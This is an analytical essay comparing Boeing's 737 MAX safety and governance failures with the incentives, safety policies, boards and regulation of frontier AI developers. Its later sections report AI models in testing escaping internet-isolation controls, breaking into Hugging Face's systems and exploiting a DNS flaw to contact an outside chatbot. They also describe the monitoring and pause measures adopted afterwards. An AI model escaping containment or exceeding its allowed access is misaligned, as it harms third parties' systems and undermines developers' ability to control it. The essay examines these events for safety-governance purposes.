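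FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). That could improve safety more than a final check, because workers cover up many parts before an aircraft is complete. But the airworthiness certificates apply to individual aircraft and do not show whether Boeing's engineers would now tell the FAA about a test like the one in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS.

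The certification of the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, is more relevant to design. The FAA approved it on October 20, 2026, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. Boeing once expected to deliver the first one in 2023 and now expects to deliver it in 2027, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The delay suggests that commercial urgency no longer decides the date on its own, but it doesn't show whether Boeing became more careful or the FAA became harder to satisfy. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) reported in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that by December, Canada's regulator expected to give its own approval within weeks.

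Boeing still has strong reasons to hurry. In October it had 1,555 undelivered orders for the MAX 10, more than 30 percent of its 737 MAX backlog. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) calls the planned increase in production integral to Boeing's financial turnaround. Boeing has also opened another 737 assembly line in Everett, but in November the FAA was still finishing an audit that the company had to pass before it could deliver aircraft from that line.

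So far Boeing has raised production more slowly than it planned. Ortberg said output was taking longer to stabilize at 47 a month because wing production had lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. He was also cautious about going to 52, as CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month* noted. In 2018, by contrast, Boeing kept increasing production after Pierson's warning. The slower pace may reflect greater caution, but the wing shortage would have forced Boeing to wait anyway.

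On November 9, 2026, Stephanie Pope, who runs Boeing's airliner division, told employees that the company would cut about 5 percent of the division's workforce, according to KIRO 7's *Boeing to cut 5% of commercial airplane workforce as production ramp slows* (2026). The next day, Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, told a conference in Montreal that people keep reporting problems if they feel heard, respected and "protected." He warned that managers who rely only on dashboards can lose touch with the factory floor, where difficult information usually emerges first, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026).

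Ruhmann's advice addresses the panel's criticisms well, but the job cuts may work against it. Earlier layoffs at Boeing left employees less secure, and the panel had identified furlough rankings as a way to punish unit members. If managers use similar rankings to choose whom to dismiss, an engineer who recently delayed an aircraft has reason to worry, even if no manager intends to retaliate. Boeing's relations with its engineers were already delicate. Johnsson (2026) reports in *Boeing tightens its belt as crucial SPEEA contract vote looms* that in September the engineers were weighing trust as well as pay before a contract vote, while the company restricted hiring and travel.

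A year without a serious production failure would be only weak evidence that the reforms have worked. At 47 aircraft a month, Boeing would build 564 in a year. Suppose, using invented figures, that one aircraft in 1,000 leaves the factory with a fault as dangerous as the missing bolts. The chance of a year with no such aircraft is e^(−0.564), or about 57 percent. If the reforms had halved the rate, the chance would be e^(−0.282), or about 75 percent. A reader who started out thinking it equally likely that the reforms had halved the rate or done nothing would, after one clean year, raise the probability of success from 50 percent to 75 ÷ (75 + 57), or about 57 percent.

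### Why change has been slow

Five years after the first crash, Boeing delivered an aircraft with four bolts missing, and the expert panel found employees who still feared retaliation. One possible reason is that old habits persisted. Employees in every kind of job told the panel that they doubted the safety programs would last. The panel quoted James Reason, a psychologist who studied organizational accidents. He thought that organizations often make dramatic commitments to safety after a disaster but do not sustain them, and that a safety culture grows gradually out of practical measures.

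Employees' doubts may come from what they have seen of the safety program itself, rather than from habits left over from the old Boeing. The company pledged a safety management system in 2015, introduced one after the crashes, and then kept rewriting its manuals. An employee who saw this could reasonably conclude that the program might not last. Employees who expect a program to disappear have little reason to learn it, so their skepticism could slow the reform even if they care a great deal about safety.

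There is more direct evidence that the reform was incomplete. In early 2024 some engineers still answered to their old supervisors, the written procedures were out of date, and Boeing had not finished the changes on its own roadmap. This weakens any claim that Boeing tried a new structure and its culture kept it from working. It is unclear why the changes were still unfinished, since Boeing had announced the new reporting lines for engineers in 2019 and reorganized the ODA in 2021. This may be partly because managers attached to the old arrangements were slow to give them up.

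Delivery pressure alone, without habit, could have produced the same results. Executives' bonuses depended little on product safety, and the managers in the union's case reportedly objected to cost and delay. Reversing the old incentives would have helped to test whether pressure was enough to explain the results, but Boeing never did so in isolation. It changed its structure first, left most of the financial rewards alone until 2024, and then worked under an FAA production limit.

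These explanations are difficult to separate because habit, an old supervisor's control of pay and schedule pressure from a late aircraft could each keep an engineer in the ODA unit quiet, alone or together. Interviews might not give a reliable answer, since people do not always know which pressure influenced them.

Boeing could learn more by comparing survey answers from ODA engineers who had new supervisors in early 2024 with answers from those who still reported to their old ones. If those with new supervisors reported much less interference on similar programs, the change in reporting line would probably be the reason. If both groups reported the same amount, habit or delivery pressure would be a more likely cause of the interference. Boeing could then repeat the survey as production rises from 47 aircraft a month, because renewed interference at higher rates would point to delivery pressure.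 The comparison would be imperfect, since Boeing may have moved engineers first in the departments that were easiest to change, and it becomes harder to make as more engineers move.

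## What the Boeing case implies for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Like Boeing, they compete with a few close rivals to sell a complex product that they understand far better than any regulator does. Several writers have drawn lessons for them from Boeing, mostly from the certification of the 737 MAX rather than the merger.

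### Published comparisons

Most of the comparisons are about who checks the product. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) argued that governments come under intense pressure to hand regulatory work to industry, even in aviation. It proposed giving the work to independent private regulators under government supervision. In its example, a safety company would have had to guarantee that a new aircraft was safe and that typical pilots could learn to fly it within a day. That company would have had good reason to test whether pilots could cope with MCAS. But it would also have needed Boeing to explain MCAS, and even the FAA did not fully understand the system until 2019.

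*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes from Boeing's history that AI companies need independent auditors. Part of its evidence is Boeing's 2016 survey of authorized representatives. *Certified Safe* (2024) uses the FAA's 2024 grounding of the 737 MAX 9 to argue for a power to recall AI models, since a developer might profit from leaving an unsafe model in use.

*What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, focuses more on how habits form. It argues that executives may sincerely care about safety but take a shortcut when a launch date approaches, and that repeated shortcuts can shape a company's culture. Its only evidence from inside an AI company is a remark by a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI.

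The fullest comparison comes from Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalized deviance in a study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they come to regard the practice as normal. Barkett and colleagues describe four conditions that encourage this:

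- pressure to produce
- false assurance from earlier success
- a division of labor that keeps warnings from people who could act on them
- regulators who grow too close to the industry

They find all four at AI developers. They also argue that Boeing's culture systematically overrode its engineers' concerns, which is too simple, because test pilots and other engineers were among those who discounted the warnings about MCAS. Their three cases, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, all ended in disaster, so, as they acknowledge, the cases can show how such drift works but not how often it leads to an accident.

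### Investors and the limits on their votes

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on the Nasdaq. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual division of power, which should keep outside investors from controlling the company.

| Shares | Who holds them | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
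| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| Class F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

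The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Under the original design, they would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects.

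The trust's independence has limits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees side with them. With 50.1 percent of the general vote, the founders can block a hostile shareholder campaign, but the arrangement then depends heavily on the judgment of seven people.

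The Boeing case points to a more basic weakness in denying investors votes, which is that they can still influence a company through its share price. Boeing's shareholders never voted on MCAS, but executives watched the share price closely, and it determined much of their pay. An AI developer that denies investors votes can still pay its staff in shares. In a hypothetical example, if a researcher owns $5 million of stock and delaying a release would lower the price by 3 percent, the delay would cost the researcher $150,000. That is a much stronger incentive than the extra week's pay that Boeing offered most non-union employees in 2000.

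*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so the leases equal about six years of revenue at that rate. He also counts $131 billion on hand, so Anthropic could still afford to wait for a safety test, just as Boeing could have afforded more testing.

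OpenAI changed its corporate form in October 2025, after reaching an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the new for-profit company, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*. The foundation appoints the company's whole board, which must consider only OpenAI's mission when it decides safety and security questions, Claims Journal reported. OpenAI had first proposed a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain. The attorneys general obtained a real concession, though one critic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask them to modify the agreement if it interfered with a stock listing.

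Hiring can also bring a new outlook into a company without a merger. Fortune (2024) described a clash of cultures at OpenAI after ChatGPT's success, when hundreds of people joined, many from product, sales and marketing. Earlier employees had come from AI research or safety. This is the nearest counterpart to the view that Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas's culture. But OpenAI hired the newcomers to run a growing business, so its incentives were changing at the same time.

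### Rivals and release dates

In 2011 Boeing dropped its plan for a new aircraft because Airbus was about to win a large order. OpenAI's safety policy also allows it to change its plans in response to a competitor. In April 2025 the company announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It promised to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

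Anthropic may have given way to the same pressure. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that competition led the company in February 2026 to weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The piece is a short news summary, so it is thin evidence of a motive. But Mowshowitz reached a compatible view from the stock-market filing, in which he found Anthropic willing to host outside evaluators but not to slow development unless the whole industry did.

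OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence against a simple parallel with Boeing. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run stayed on hold and that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays." Monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitored.

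OpenAI paused a second time after a smaller incident. On September 20, a model in training exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it found the cause and added two independent blocks, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). After the Lion Air crash, by contrast, Boeing kept delivering the 737 MAX and its directors raised the dividend.

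OpenAI's response on September 20 was still slower than its own standard may have required. Under a rule it set in August for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. It also disclosed the delay, whereas Boeing kept quiet about its test pilot's slow response to MCAS.

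Outsiders cannot infer from either pause how OpenAI would act if waiting meant losing a large customer to a rival. Both pauses were short, and both followed a security failure that would have been embarrassing to ignore.

### Testing, safety staff and the board

Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, but the FAA still had to approve the aircraft. No American regulator has to approve a frontier AI model before its release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company itself decided that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also chose the safeguards for releasing it.

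In its policy, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In July some experts had told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have reached that level. Because the policy was OpenAI's own, the company judged both whether the promise applied and whether the company had kept it.

Laws have begun to make such policies compulsory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses risk under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. But a developer can comply with a weak framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) therefore assessed what twelve companies' frameworks commit them to, using 65 criteria adapted partly from other high-risk industries. The MCAS case is a reason to examine those commitments, because the FAA, in an unfinished review, found no breach of the rules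 in a system that had already contributed to one crash.

Outsiders do some of the checking. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI has third parties test its most capable models before release. These outsiders may well know more about AI than an ordinary regulator would, but unlike the FAA, they cannot stop a release.

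OpenAI's safety advisers also have limited authority. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. At Boeing, a unit member's refusal to sign could at least hold up an approval. Outsiders know little about who decides safety researchers' pay and promotion at AI companies, so they cannot tell whether those researchers depend on product managers as Boeing's unit members did.

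ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, after they accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. The researchers argued that their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and the company defended its decision (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*). Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, other researchers may have become more cautious about what they say.

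David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, criticized the company's culture that month and called for standards like those of the nuclear industry, according to WRKO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). He spoke before any disaster comparable to the 737 MAX crashes, so hindsight distorts his account less than it distorts many later accounts of Boeing. But people who leave a company and write about it are seldom typical of its staff.

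OpenAI's board is formally better equipped to oversee safety than Boeing's was before the crashes. Its foundation has a safety and security committee that may be able to halt a release, while Boeing had no board committee responsible for airplane safety. But that power will help little if the committee learns of a danger only from the managers who want to go ahead. OpenAI's earlier board removed Altman in 2023, saying it did not trust him to share safety-relevant information candidly. He soon returned, and the safety-focused directors lost their positions, as Lawfare recounted. According to *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours interview about the restructuring, nearly the same people now sit on the boards of the foundation and the for-profit company.

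### How AI models differ from aircraft

Aircraft makers work to certification standards that regulators built up over decades, often after accidents. An examiner can ask whether a design survives the failure of one sensor. AI developers have no equally settled list of failures to test for. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI thinks developers should have to document safety this way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as aviation's will be hard, because new kinds of behavior emerge as models become more capable.

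Within hours, a developer can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. Boeing took far longer to change the 737 MAX, and regulators kept the aircraft grounded in the meantime. Quick repair makes a mistake less harmful, but it may also tempt a company to release a model early and fix it later. Repair does not help if the model has already leaked data or broken into another system, and a developer cannot recall a model whose files the public has downloaded.

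Unlike an airliner that is still being designed, an AI model can also cause harm before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and the main one was a research model that the company had no plans to release. A regulator that examined only finished products, as the FAA largely does, would have been too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, accordingly sets out separate safeguards for research, use by employees and public release.

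Founders still run many AI companies, while Boeing's founder had been gone for decades by 1997. The finding that stock options had almost no link with product recalls at companies run by their founders is mildly encouraging. However, a founder with firm control can refuse investors' demands but can also ignore a board's concerns.

Barkett and colleagues add that people in AI are much more aware of the danger than Boeing or NASA were at a comparable stage, but they argue that awareness does not protect a company whose structure stays the same. Boeing's experience partly supports this, since its unit members knew how to report undue pressure but many still feared the consequences of doing so.

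### Which remedy fits which reading

If McDonnell Douglas's managers changed Boeing by bringing their own outlook, AI companies should be most careful about whom they hire and promote. They might choose leaders who have stopped a profitable project for safety reasons, and give new product managers the same safety training as researchers. Boeing's 2025 values campaign took a related approach, which Hopkins considers misdirected. If his criticism also holds for AI companies, rewriting a company's values could change little as long as it still promoted people for meeting release dates.

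If incentives explain Boeing's problems, the remedy is to change pay and authority. Barkett and colleagues would give safety staff the power to delay a release, and managers who want to ship could not override them. They would also require a written answer to every formal safety objection. A company could also let its board committee set the pay of senior safety staff. The evidence on Boeing supports such changes better than it supports a values campaign, because employees described cost targets, appraisals and reporting lines in detail. But Boeing's reforms suggest that a company can announce a new reporting line and still leave people under their old supervisors for years.

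If market pressure was the main cause, no company can solve the problem alone. A small example with invented payoffs shows why. Two developers must each decide whether to release a model now or wait for more tests. Each number is the first developer's gain minus its share of any harm.

| First developer | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 3 | 0 |
| Releases | 4 | 1 |
| Releases and pays a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

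Without a penalty, the first developer gains one point by releasing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and get 1 point each. If both had waited, each would have gotten 3. Any penalty above one point makes waiting the better choice for each developer. OpenAI paused alone in 2026, so the real payoffs are not always this harsh.

A law could bind every American developer at once. One proposal in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Congress could also make developers liable for harm their models cause to other people, which would act like the penalty in the example.

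Government evaluators inside an AI company would reverse the arrangement at Boeing, where company employees acted for the regulator. They could see test results that managers might leave out of a report. The government would still need enough staff and expertise, which the FAA lacked on the 737 MAX. The evaluators might also come to identify with the people they worked beside.

Developers have asked for common rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the companies, along with government measures that change their incentives. OpenAI was already working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Companies that want to slow down but fear falling behind their rivals would ask for such rules. But experts who spoke to the Associated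 Press thought Anthropic and OpenAI were also trying to set the terms of their own regulation, as PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported. The FAA's delegation to Boeing is a reason to take that concern seriously.

### Warning signs

Outsiders could look for several signs that an AI company is repeating Boeing's mistakes before anyone is hurt.

| Sign at an AI developer | Counterpart at Boeing | What to check |
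|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements loosen after a rival's release | Airbus's orders changed Boeing's plan for a new aircraft | Dates of policy changes and rival releases |
| The company presents a much more capable model as a minor update and tests it less | Employees described MCAS as an addition to an existing system | Gains in capability beside the tests performed |
| Staff know of a bad test result that regulators and users do not | The test pilot's slow response to MCAS | Internal test records beside published ones |
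| People who delay a release get worse reviews or leave | The union's complaint about two engineers' reviews | Reviews and departures, through an independent investigator |
| Leaders reject more safety recommendations as a release date approaches | Managers refused synthetic airspeed because of cost and training | A yearly count of rejected recommendations |
| Directors hear about safety only from senior managers | The board had no procedure for receiving safety reports | Who briefs the board's safety committee |

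Only the first sign is easy for outsiders to check now. Barkett and colleagues suggest using it to tell learning from drift. A company's policy changes should follow new safety information if it is learning and competitors' moves if it is drifting. OpenAI has done some of both. It introduced its 2025 clause about rivals in response to competition, and its restrictions in the summer and autumn of 2026 in response to security failures.

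The test is weak in practice because AI companies release models so often that almost any policy change comes soon after a rival's launch. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all days fall within a month after a rival's release, and that a company loosens its policy eight times. By coincidence alone, six or more of the eight changes would fall within those periods about 14 percent of the time. Drafts and board papers that record the reason for each change would be much better evidence, just as the minutes of Boeing's June 2013 meeting about MCAS were.
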